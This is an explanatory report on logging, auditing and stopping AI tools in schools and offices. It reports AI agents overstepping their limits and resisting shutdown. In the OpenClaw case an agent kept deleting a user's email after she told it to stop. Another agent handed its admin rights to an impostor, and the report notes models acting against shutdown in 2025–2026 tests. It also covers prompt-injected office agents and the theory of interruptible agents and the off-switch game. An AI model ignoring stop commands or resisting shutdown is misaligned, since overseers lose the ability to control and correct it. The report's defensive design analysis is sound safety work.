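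The organisation's mail server can supply an outside log for the office agent. Comparing the two logs once a day would reveal any email that the agent sent but didn't record. For the marking system, the number of marks in the results database should equal the number in the log. Outside records contain less context. The mail server records that an email was sent but not which request prompted it, so staff need both kinds of log. Wang and colleagues found few systems that combine them.

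Clocks also have to agree. If the mail server's clock runs 90 seconds slow, its log will show that the support plan was sent before the administrator approved it, and she may be accused of skipping the check. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, lets the required accuracy vary with the type of event but requires the tool's documentation to justify the accuracy chosen. For the office agent, accuracy to within about a second would probably be enough.

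The system should also record who reads or exports the log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording each inspection as a separate event in the audit trail. In a school, this would help deter staff from browsing pupils' chats out of curiosity, and would show whose messages they had opened if they did.

The delay these protections add is a poor reason to leave them out. Nian and colleagues report that one system, which checks each action against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

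### From a suspicious mark to a repair

Logs also help people stop a tool at the right time and correct its errors afterwards. Suppose a marking system has 20,000 scripts to mark over two days. At 14:10 on the second day, the supplier installs version 32, which wrongly drops the second page of any long answer. Early that evening, the senior examiner opens a fluent essay that received one mark out of seven.

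The log entry shows that the model received only the first page. She searches for other two-page answers and finds the same problem in every one marked since 14:10 and in none marked earlier. One odd mark might not have justified halting the whole batch, but she now has good evidence for stopping the system, because the fault began with a known update and is still affecting new scripts.

Next she needs to know how far the harm has spread. The system has marked 6,000 scripts under version 32, and 840 of them run to a second page. Of those 840, 500 have marks in the results database, and 60 of these marks have reached schools as provisional results. If she had searched for suspiciously low marks instead, she would have found far fewer scripts, because a pupil who deserved six and got four doesn't stand out.

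The exam board uses the same entries to work out what to undo. It withdraws the 500 marks from the database, contacts the schools that received the 60, and has examiners mark all 840 scripts again. The wrong marks stay in the log in case a pupil later asks why a result changed. Without the version and input fields, the board might have had to re-mark all 20,000 scripts.

Her count of 840 depends on having identified the right fault. She can test this by asking examiners to re-mark a few dozen one-page scripts from the same version. If those marks are also wrong, the update has caused another fault and the board needs to search more widely.

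For the office agent, the equivalent is a list of every email it sent and every record it changed after reading a planted instruction. Staff can restore a changed record if the log holds the old value. For emails already sent, they can at least use the log to see whom to contact.

### Reviewing a sample

Logs are usually too long to read in full, so reviewers often draw records at random. If n random records contain no failures, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

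To see why, let p be the share of all records that contain a failure. Each record drawn has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer can rule out any value of p that would make a clean sample very unlikely, which by convention means less likely than 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

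For 300 clean records, this gives a limit of 1%. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, a sample of 300 would contain no failures at most about one time in 20. The rule also holds only if the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer misses half of them, the limit rises to about 6/n, or 2% for the same 300 records.

A 1% limit is of little use when failures are rare but serious. Ruling out a fault as rare as the one in Massachusetts, which affected one essay in 536, takes about 1,600 clean records. Missed safeguarding concerns are even harder to rule out. In the earlier school district example, one AI tutor message in 10,000 was a real concern, so a daily sample of 300 messages would have a 3% chance of including one. Ruling out a rate of one missed concern in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean messages, or about 167 hours of reading at 20 seconds each.

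The rule works for records drawn independently, so it can mislead when failures cluster. A reviewer might pull ten whole conversations of 30 messages each and count them as 300 records. If a fault tends to affect a whole conversation, this is closer to a sample of ten, and the limit is nearer 30% than 1%.

Even a random sample can only put an upper limit on the average failure rate. Among 20,000 scripts, a 1% failure rate means 200 wrong marks, and all of them could belong to a few schools with a faulty scanner. If one school submitted 100 of the scripts, there is a 22% chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them. The average also applies only to the period the sample came from, so a clean sample from last week is not evidence that a version installed this morning works.

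A better plan is to review some records from every school, language group and software version, and all records in small, risky categories, such as essays with zero marks or emails with outside attachments. Random sampling still helps reviewers notice common faults that nobody has thought to search for.

### Standards and research

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and two linked standards on AI logging, one international and one European, are now well advanced. Voting on a draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, closed in February 2026, and by June the standard had reached the final-draft stage, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the international standard a 2026 date but still lists the European version as a final draft.

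The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and is further from completion. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. The draft used to be broader, and Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2025), described Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026, ISS (2026) had a separate Part 3 for transparency and human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) now lists Part 3 as human oversight alone, with a draft dated September. If a supplier claims to follow "EN 18229", a buyer should ask which part and which draft.

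Under the ISO/IEC draft, suppliers choose which events to log based on risk. They have to justify their choices in the technical documentation and specify how failures are handled, such as the log running out of space. The draft covers events from ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, so the log should include staff interventions as well as the tool's own activity. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German technology organisation that sells advice in this area, adds failed operations, retries and fallbacks to the list. It also notes that the standard sets no fixed format, so logs from two compliant products could look quite different.

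CEN's draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Under this definition, the supplier or a public authority does the verifying. The draft also lists monitoring by the deploying organisation as a purpose of logging, but a log could satisfy an authority and still be useless to a safeguarding lead who can't open or understand it.

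Researchers have built working audit trails, but mostly as prototypes. Ojewale and colleagues released a small open-source library as a proof of concept. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion and reordering they tried, though mainly on synthetic workloads. Their most useful result for ordinary staff may be that structured fields make logs easier to search. When they looked for actions that had triggered a safety rule, queries on structured fields returned only relevant records, while about 99% of plain text search results were irrelevant. If a supplier provides its log as a long text file after an incident, staff may struggle to find anything in it. Tamper protection is also rare, and Nian and colleagues found it in only two of the existing approaches they surveyed.

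### Keeping records and keeping less

UK and EU data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, a principle known as data minimisation. An investigator would like a complete log, but the AI tutor's would include what pupils typed about their families, their health and each other, and anyone who broke into the log would get all of it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues against recording as much as possible, because an exhaustive record can contain more data about workers and users than a dispute requires and still be unavailable to the person harmed.

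Some suppliers offer services that they promise will store nothing. Buyers should check what this promise covers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) noted that a "no-logging" option from Google kept logs for 72 hours at the time. The promise may also bind the company that runs the model but not the education company whose product uses it. If nobody keeps a record, a complaint about what an AI tutor told a pupil has to rely on her memory or any screenshot she took.

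*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping complete logs for a default initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. The length of that period should depend on how late a harm can come to light, which is the basis CEN's draft uses for irreversible harm. An exam board would need its marking records until the last appeal is over, whereas most complaints about a misdirected email probably arrive within days. The organisation can also keep some fields longer than others, for example by deleting the text of tutor chats after a month but keeping times, versions, alerts and staff decisions for a year.

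Deleting a record from a hash-chained log breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* stores the sensitive text separately in encrypted form and chains only its fingerprint. When the retention period ends, the system erases the text and adds a record of the erasure. The chain remains valid, and the decision stays on record without the text behind it. Somebody could still guess a very short message, such as "yes", and test the guess against the fingerprint, unless the system adds a random value to the message before computing the fingerprint.

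Pseudonyms let most people work with the log without seeing names. The school keeps the list that links each code, such as P-204, to a parent, and gives the supplier only the codes. This protection is limited, because a pupil who mentions her street, her brother and her football team can still be identified. The safeguarding lead also needs to be able to match a code to a name within minutes, even when the person who keeps the list is on holiday.

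Tiered access limits who can read the full text. In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, the ordinary log holds fingerprints and redacted summaries that point to fuller records under stricter control. A teacher might see that an alert went out, while only the safeguarding lead could open the conversation. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But each batch of events also has a master key, and anyone who obtains it, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

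With customer-held logs, the supplier's software sends each record to storage that the deploying organisation controls, and the supplier keeps no copy. The supplier then can't secretly alter old records, and it has no archive of children's conversations that could leak. The school has to protect that archive instead, which a small primary school may do worse than a large company would. Faults that affect many customers slightly also become harder to spot. A Massachusetts district looking only at its own log might have attributed its few wrong scores to ordinary marking errors.

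## What it means to stop an AI tool

A tool is interruptible if authorised people can pause, redirect or stop it while it is running, and the tool does not prevent them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the expert report by Bengio and colleagues, has a slightly stricter principle of interruptibility for agents, under which people can "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

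Pausing the office agent leaves its half-written reply in place, ready to continue. Redirecting it changes what it does next without ending the task, for example by telling it to draft replies instead of sending them. Stopping it ends the task. Reversing differs from these because whether it is possible depends more on the action than on the tool. An agent that is easy to stop can still do things no one can reverse, such as emailing a confidential file.

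A buyer who asks whether staff can stop a product may get a "yes" that refers to something else:

- Overriding means rejecting or reversing one output while the tool keeps running. An examiner who raises a mark from two to five has overridden the marking system, which then marks the next script in the same way as before.
- A refusal comes from the tool, as when the AI tutor declines to write a pupil's essay. No supervisor chose it, and a reworded request may get round it.
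- Undoing repairs an effect afterwards. Staff can restore a deleted calendar entry while the agent that deleted it carries on deleting others.
- Withdrawal from service takes a product out of use altogether. It is usually a management decision that takes days or weeks.
- An automatic time limit ends a session after, say, 30 minutes (England's school standards also cover limits on use). It does nothing about a harmful answer in the second minute, and it may cut off a pupil in the middle of something important.

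### Who builds the stop and who uses it

The Singapore Consensus divides the work between the company that develops an agent and the organisation that deploys it. Developers should build shutdown and override controls outside the agent's "reasoning loop", the cycle in which the model reads a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. A stop command sent as a message within that cycle works only if the model responds to it correctly. Developers should also provide ways to redirect an agent mid-task, and a range of responses that runs from slowing it down to pausing it, isolating it and shutting it down completely.

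Perez explains that a control outside the model is more dependable because the model can't send an email itself. It only produces a request, which an ordinary program carries out using the password or digital key for the mail account. If staff cancel that key or cut the connection, the program can no longer send anything, whatever the model writes.

Organisations that deploy an AI tool decide when to intervene, and they match the response to how serious the problem is. A school might let its office agent continue after it writes a clumsy greeting, restrict it to drafts after it attaches the wrong file, and shut it down if it starts following instructions from a stranger's email.

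The Consensus makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for reversing its effects. That may be the deploying organisation, the company providing the platform, or both. Shared control could cause trouble. The office agent may run on its supplier's servers and act through a mail account that the school manages on a third company's system. If the agent makes mistakes, the school can correct its own calendar, but it may need the mail company to recover messages that the agent permanently deleted. The three organisations need to agree in advance who will reverse which effects.

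The principle is more a design target than a finding about current products. Bengio and colleagues drew it largely from government frameworks and what AI companies have published about their own practices, and they don't report tests of whether the stop controls work.

### Where a stop can act

A stop can affect anything from one answer to every customer of a supplier. The arrangements and times below are typical, though products vary.

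| What the stop affects | Who usually holds the control | How fast it acts | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | The user, or a teacher with a live view | About a second | The conversation, and any action the tool has already requested |
| One session | The user or the teacher | Seconds | All other sessions, including a new one the same pupil opens |
| One user | The teacher or a school administrator | Seconds to minutes | Other users, and the same person's other accounts |
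| One feature, such as image uploads | An administrator, or sometimes only the supplier | Minutes, or longer if the supplier has to act | The rest of the tool |
| The tool's permissions | An administrator or IT staff | Minutes | Whatever the tool may still do, such as reading and drafting |
| The tool's credentials | IT staff who run the mail or records system | Seconds to about an hour | The model, and jobs it has already passed to other systems |
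| The whole service | The supplier, although an organisation can often block its own users' access | Minutes to days | Other systems' queues, and the effects of earlier actions |

Narrow stops are easier to use because they disrupt less. A teacher will end one pupil's chat on a mild suspicion but will hesitate to end 30 in the middle of a lesson. However, a narrow stop is the wrong response to a fault that affects everyone. If an update made the AI tutor explain fractions wrongly, ending one chat leaves 29 pupils with the same bad explanation.

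Permissions determine what an agent may do inside an account, while credentials are the passwords or digital keys that let it in. Restricting an agent's permissions is often a more useful first step than revoking its credentials, because an agent that can only draft still saves the office some work. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar approach, the "containment ladder" from IBM's AGENTSAFE framework. It first limits how often the agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases activates a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover.

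Cancelling credentials is more thorough but can take effect more slowly than it appears to. Many online services issue temporary passes that last about an hour, and some keep accepting a pass after staff have cancelled the permission behind it. An agent can therefore continue to send mail after the administrator's screen shows "access removed".

A supplier may have no control narrow enough for the problem. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore worldwide access to the publicly released one until 1 July. A school could face a smaller version of this problem if its only control turns off the AI tutor for everyone. A teacher worried about one chat would then have to either do nothing or interrupt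 every mathematics lesson in the school.

A stop control can also cover too little. The European Commission explains in its 2024 guide to EU machinery law that when machines work together, a stop control must also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Where different controls stop different zones, the manufacturer must show clearly which parts belong to which zone. An administrator's console for AI tools could likewise list what each switch turns off. Such a list might have explained why photographs showed pupils using the Gemini app at an Ohio high school where the principal said Gemini was off.

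### Reaching a safe state

Stopping a tool doesn't necessarily make the situation safe. A tool is in a safe state when it causes no further harm and leaves no task dangerously half done. Factory engineers face the same problem with cranes, where cutting the power is dangerous if the power is holding up the load.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), an international standard better known by its number, IEC 60204-1, includes three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a manufacturer of robot arms, defines them as follows:

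- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to an orderly halt and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

The electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop because the machine has no power to guide it to a halt. It may still be the right choice in an emergency. A manual from the motor manufacturer JVL quotes the standard's rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and must override every other function. Category 2 is not for dangerous situations, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor company wenglor. Its power stays on, so a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again. For this reason, EU machinery law requires the control system to monitor such a stop and keep the machine still until someone deliberately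 restarts it.

The standard covers machines' electrical equipment, but its categories carry over fairly well to software. A category 0 stop immediately ends the program or blocks its credentials. A category 1 stop lets the program finish or cancel its current step, clears its queue and then removes its access. A category 2 stop pauses the program, which keeps its credentials and its place in the task.

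A pause is fine while an administrator checks a colleague's instructions, but not when an agent is following a planted instruction, because the paused agent still has access to the mailbox and the next incoming message could trigger it again. Even an orderly category 1 stop gives a hijacked agent a few more seconds to act. Staff should probably cut its access immediately and clean up by hand.

Cleaning up starts with queued jobs. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. If the office agent has scheduled 400 emails for four o'clock, the mail server will send them even if the agent has been stopped. Staff have to stop the queue too, and read it before deleting it, since a clinic's queue may include the only notice telling a patient to stop eating before an operation.

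A half-finished job can be worse than a finished one or none at all. Suppose the agent is telling 400 families that the school will close early, and the administrator stops it after 180 messages. The other 220 families don't know to collect their children. The safe state includes a list of who has received the message, so staff can contact the rest. Changes to records have the same problem. If an agent cancels a patient's old appointment and stops before booking the new one, the patient has no appointment. Database designers avoid this by grouping the steps so either all take effect or none do.

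Halting the marking system does not correct marks that schools have already received, so the exam board has to recall those as well. A halt close to results day can also cause harm, because pupils could lose their course places if marks are late. If the board has no examiners ready to take over, staff will feel pressure to leave a doubtful system running.

The hardest case is a pupil telling the AI tutor that she wants to hurt herself. A category 0 stop would leave her with a blank screen, and she might think she had done something wrong. A better design would stop the model from replying but keep the chat window open, show a message the supplier wrote in advance, and alert the safeguarding lead. The message has to be true, so during a lesson it can say that an adult is coming, but at eleven at night it may have to direct her to a crisis line. If trained staff are available, one of them can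 take over the chat, which is closer to redirecting the tool than stopping it.

The alert has to work after the model stops. Some machinery functions must also keep running in an emergency, and the European Commission's guide gives cooling systems and dust extractors as examples. For an AI tool, these functions would include the alerts, the log and any way for the user to reach a person.

A stopped tool must also stay stopped. Under the machinery rules, releasing an emergency stop must only allow a restart, not trigger one. Stop controls also take priority over start controls, so one operator can't accidentally cancel another's stop. Software can easily break both rules. Online services often automatically restart a program that closes unexpectedly, which helps after a crash but can also undo an administrator's deliberate stop.

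### How much happens before a stop

Even a stop that works perfectly takes time. Between the start of a fault and the halt, the number of actions a tool takes is

actions before the halt = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the control + time to take effect).

Suppose the office agent starts sending five wrong replies a second. The administrator takes 20 seconds to notice, 5 to decide and 10 to reach the right screen, and the stop takes effect 5 seconds later. In those 40 seconds, the agent sends 200 wrong replies. If the system had limited the agent to one action every 10 seconds, it would have sent four.

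Improving the button helps much less. Even if the administrator could halt the agent instantly with a single key, she would need 25 seconds to notice and decide, and the agent would send 125 replies in that time. The example also assumes that she is at her desk. If she is at lunch and notices after half an hour, the agent sends about 9,100 replies without the limit and about 180 with it.

For the marking system, almost all the delay comes before anyone notices a problem. In the earlier example of a faulty update, the system marked 6,000 scripts before the senior examiner noticed. If that took four hours, it marked 1,500 an hour, or 25 a minute. Reaching the stop control a minute sooner would spare 25 scripts, and noticing the fault an hour sooner would spare 1,500. The exam board would therefore gain more from an automatic check that every page of an answer had reached the model than from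 a quicker way to stop the system.

An automatic cut-out can remove most of the human delay. If it halts an agent after 20 outgoing emails in one minute, it will stop an agent that sends five a second after four seconds. Perez notes that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself before it calls a person. This works when the fault shows up as something a program can count, but a limit on volume would not catch one confidential file going to one wrong address.

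Rate limits also slow down legitimate work. At one action every ten seconds, sending separate emails to 400 families takes 67 minutes, so a school would want an exception for bulk messages that a person has approved. A limit on email also has to count recipients, because otherwise the agent could reach all 400 families with a single email that counts as one action.

A school can require human approval for only the few actions that matter most, instead of slowing everything. Bengio and colleagues cite guidance from Singapore's government that names four occasions for this approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, behaviour outside the usual pattern, and limits set by the user. Suppose 20 of the agent's 200 actions would send attachments to outside addresses. If each of those 20 needs approval, no attachment will leave before the halt unless someone approves it by mistake. Keeping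 the list short matters because people who see confirmation requests all day start to approve them without looking.

The other 180 actions might be draft replies, calendar entries and emails moved to the wrong folder. These are more a nuisance than a disaster if the system has saved the data needed to reverse them. Bengio and colleagues describe Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that staff can reverse each group at once. Without such a feature, an administrator would have to work through 180 log entries one by one.

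Sometimes a small design change makes an action reversible. A system can move files to a recycling folder instead of erasing them, or keep outgoing mail in an outbox for two minutes. In the first example, the administrator halted the agent after 40 seconds, so with a two-minute delay all 200 wrong replies would still be in the outbox. She would also have to stop the outbox, or the mail server would send them even though the agent had stopped.

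The European Commission's guide describes an emergency stop as a back-up to a machine's guards and protective devices, not a substitute for them. An AI tool's equivalent of guards are rate limits, approval for irreversible actions, and ways to undo other actions. These matter as much as the stop button because they work before anyone has noticed a problem. In the example, the agent sent half of its wrong replies before anyone noticed.

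### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop depends on institutions as well as engineering. He asks four questions about it:

1. What can people technically stop, at what point, and with what side effects?
2. Who has the authority to stop it?
3. What evidence is enough to justify stopping it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in making or challenging that decision?

The last two are easy to confuse. A run of strangely low marks is evidence. Deciding whose knowledge counts means deciding whether a teacher's complaint about those marks is enough to halt the system or a statistician has to confirm the pattern first.

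He then compares four kinds of system, using a familiar example of each.

| Example | How it stops | Who can stop it | Evidence and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | One button, with an immediate and usually safe halt | Anyone present | Anyone can see the danger |
| Process plant | A fixed sequence, because an abrupt halt can release heat, pressure or chemicals | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Experts set the thresholds in advance |
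| Railway | Brakes and signals, coordinated with the trains around it | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and act | Both passengers and professionals have useful knowledge |
| AI agent | Several controls, each of which halts only part of the activity | Developer, deploying organisation and infrastructure operator each control a part | Each party knows a part, and the agent may corrupt the evidence |

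Stopping even an escalator can be complicated. An emergency halt can throw riders off balance, and Perez says Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when their clothing caught in an escalator.

The AI tutor is mostly like an escalator, in that ending one chat is usually safe and a teacher needs no technical training to recognise a harmful answer. Pupils can have a stop button for their own chats, as pressing it needlessly affects nobody else. A button that stops the whole class should belong to the teacher, because pressing it needlessly would interrupt everyone. Even so, the person present may not have the access needed to stop the tool. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent overheats a connected oven while the only person present is a child with no account. A supply teacher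 who has no login for the tutor's dashboard is in a similar position.

The comparison with an escalator does not fit harms that build up slowly. Perez describes an assistant that drifts from its task through a series of steps, none of which would justify a stop. Similarly, a pupil may hand a little more thinking over to the tutor each week. The teacher needs a trigger that covers several weeks, such as a rising share of requests for finished answers, and would probably respond by changing the tutor's settings and talking to the pupil.

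The order of the steps matters when stopping a marking system, as it does in a process plant. The senior examiner should first block the release of marks, then halt the marking, then work out which scripts are affected. If she halts the marking first, a scheduled job could publish the faulty marks while she investigates. The exam board can set a threshold for halting in advance, such as human re-marking that changes more than 5% of a sample by two marks or more.

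The people who notice a fault may have no power to stop the system. The Lowell teacher who spotted the wrong scores in Massachusetts could only query them. Perez describes a formal arrangement introduced in California after a refinery fire in 2012. Under it, any employee can recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. An exam board could give its markers a similar right to recommend a halt. It would also need to coordinate the halt, somewhat as the railway does, because schools and universities may be waiting for the results.

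If the office agent acts only through one mail account, the school's IT staff can end all its future activity by blocking that account and clearing the queue. Perez writes that no single party can stop an agentic system entirely, which is somewhat too pessimistic for this agent, perhaps because he is mainly concerned with highly autonomous systems. Stopping an agent gets harder with each additional system it can use. An agent with separate access to mail, pupil records and a payment service needs three blocks, possibly by three different people, and a forwarding rule it created last week may keep copying mail to an outside address after all three.

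The authority to stop an agent also needs protection from impostors. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An office agent should therefore never accept a stop command just because an email appears to come from the head teacher. Staff need a separate stop control that checks who they are.

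If an AI agent emails a file to the wrong parent, that parent may be the first person to notice. She has the file as evidence but can't stop the agent herself, and if she replies to the email, her reply may go only to the agent. Including a phone number in every message the agent sends would let her reach someone who can stop it.

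## Why an agent might not stop when told to

Someone with the authority to stop an agent can tell it to stop and find that it carries on. There are three main causes, and each needs a different remedy:

- The command does not reach the process that is doing the work.
- The command reaches the AI model only as text, which the model weighs against everything else it has been given to read.
- The system's objective gives it a reason to continue.

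### The inbox deletion of February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, works on making AI systems do what people intend. On 23 February 2026, she posted that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email and had not stopped when she told it to.

Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces Yue's posts and screenshot on his blog. Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. When it began deleting, she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing delete commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment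 director*, she killed the processes there.

Accounts differ on how much she lost. Goldman writes in a Fortune article from the same day, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), that the agent deleted her entire inbox. A machine-written summary, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. All three seem to be based on Yue's own posts. One command in her screenshot targeted emails from before 15 February that were not on a keep list, so "entire inbox" may be an exaggeration.

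Yue explained that the agent ignored her original instruction to wait because the instruction had been lost from the session. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. Yue's set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The instruction apparently existed only in the conversation, so nothing enforced it after it was lost.

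A model can also break a rule that is still in the text, because it has to follow the rule at every step. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that is 95% accurate on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

It is less clear why the three later messages failed. OpenClaw's current documentation page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists exact phrases that abort a run when the user sends them alone. By default, the software passes any other message to the model at the next break between steps. Under some settings, it holds the message until the whole run has finished.

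All three of Yue's messages are now on the list of abort phrases, but OpenClaw (2026) added two of them, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", only in version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after the incident. The release notes don't mention Yue, but they suggest that OpenClaw treated at least two of her messages as ordinary text when she sent them.

Yue's messages may have waited for a running command to finish, without interrupting it. A comment in the screenshot reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a loop like that could delete a lot of mail before the model next read anything. Alternatively, the model may have read her messages and carried on, perhaps because most of the text it was working from was about clearing an inbox. She couldn't have told from her phone which had happened. A log of the model's inputs would show whether it had received her messages before it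 issued more delete commands.

### Putting the control outside the model

Killing the processes on the computer worked because it bypassed the model, which a dependable stop has to do. Some products build this kind of control into the chat. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* describes commands that its gateway, the software between the user and the model, carries out directly. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a similar feature, where a few exact words starting with an exclamation mark trigger a fixed action instead of the model's normal reply.

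OpenClaw requires the stop phrase to be the whole message, so "stop, that's my real inbox" would probably go to the model as ordinary text. With looser matching, "stop the newsletter going to last year's parents" could halt the agent by mistake. A button is better, because a supervisor in a hurry shouldn't have to remember the right words.

A control outside the model can still fail to stop some of the agent's work. If OpenClaw has started a background process, its documentation advises the user to ask the agent to kill it, so the stop depends on the model again. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents to find out why people fail to stop harmful AI systems. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents and the legal or institutional authority to stop harms caused by information. Two language models coded the incidents, so these findings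 are only a rough guide.

The same reasoning applies to rules set in advance. An instruction that a school types into a chat, such as "Ask before deleting", is only a request, whereas a mail account that doesn't let the agent delete anything sets a limit that still holds after compaction. Testing the agent on a mailbox of realistic size also helps, since the problem didn't appear in Yue's small one.

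### What a learning system picks up from interruptions

In tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026, some models acted against shutdown or containment. A system that scores its plans by how much of a task they complete will give a low score to any plan in which someone switches it off halfway, so it can resist shutdown without fear or an instinct for survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

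Training can create a similar tendency by accident. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 conference paper by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot receives 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it receives nothing. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

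Nobody intended to teach it that, and in another setting the same process could teach a system to avoid the person who controls the off switch, or to disable the switch.

The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows that deleting interrupted episodes from the training data, an apparently easy fix, can create a bias of its own. Suppose staff halt a robot whenever it is about to drop a heavy box. After the trainers delete those episodes, every heavy box in the data arrives safely. The robot learns that heavy boxes are a good choice, and staff have to stop it more often.

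Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in a robot's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. When someone presses a button, a fixed policy, such as "stop moving", takes over. They call a learning system safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, its learned behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such a system does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

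Whether a system meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′ available next)

Sarsa target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the system actually takes next

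Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A simplified version of the warehouse shows the difference. Let γ be 0.9. Going through the door earns nothing, but it leads to the yard, where carrying a box is worth 1 and a shutdown is worth 0. Q-learning uses the best available action in its target, so it values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whatever the weather. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, which is a forced shutdown half the time, so its estimate averages 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in.

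According to Orseau and Armstrong, a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The natural change is to update the estimate with the action the robot would have chosen itself, instead of the one the interruption forced on it. They also prove that even an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every computable deterministic environment can be safely interruptible, so high capability alone doesn't make a system resist interruption.

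The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations and a robot that keeps trying every action in each of them. Constant interruptions would prevent the robot from trying every action, so the button must sometimes have no effect during training, though it becomes more reliable over time. A stop control that sometimes has no effect would be unacceptable in a school. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers chose the right rewards.

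An office agent built on a language model doesn't usually retrain itself each time an administrator stops it. The supplier could still introduce a bias by later training the model on records of interrupted sessions, so a buyer could reasonably ask whether the supplier does this and how it treats the interruptions.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that people can't write down exactly what they want. In their game, a robot can take an action at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. She knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot isn't sure.

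Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.9) | If the action is bad (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect overseer | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait for an overseer who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −20 × e | 9 − 11e |

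A perfect overseer blocks the action only when it is bad. This avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so waiting is worth 9 instead of 7. With an overseer who makes mistakes, waiting is worth more than acting at once only if

9 − 11e > 7, so e < 2/11, or about 0.18.

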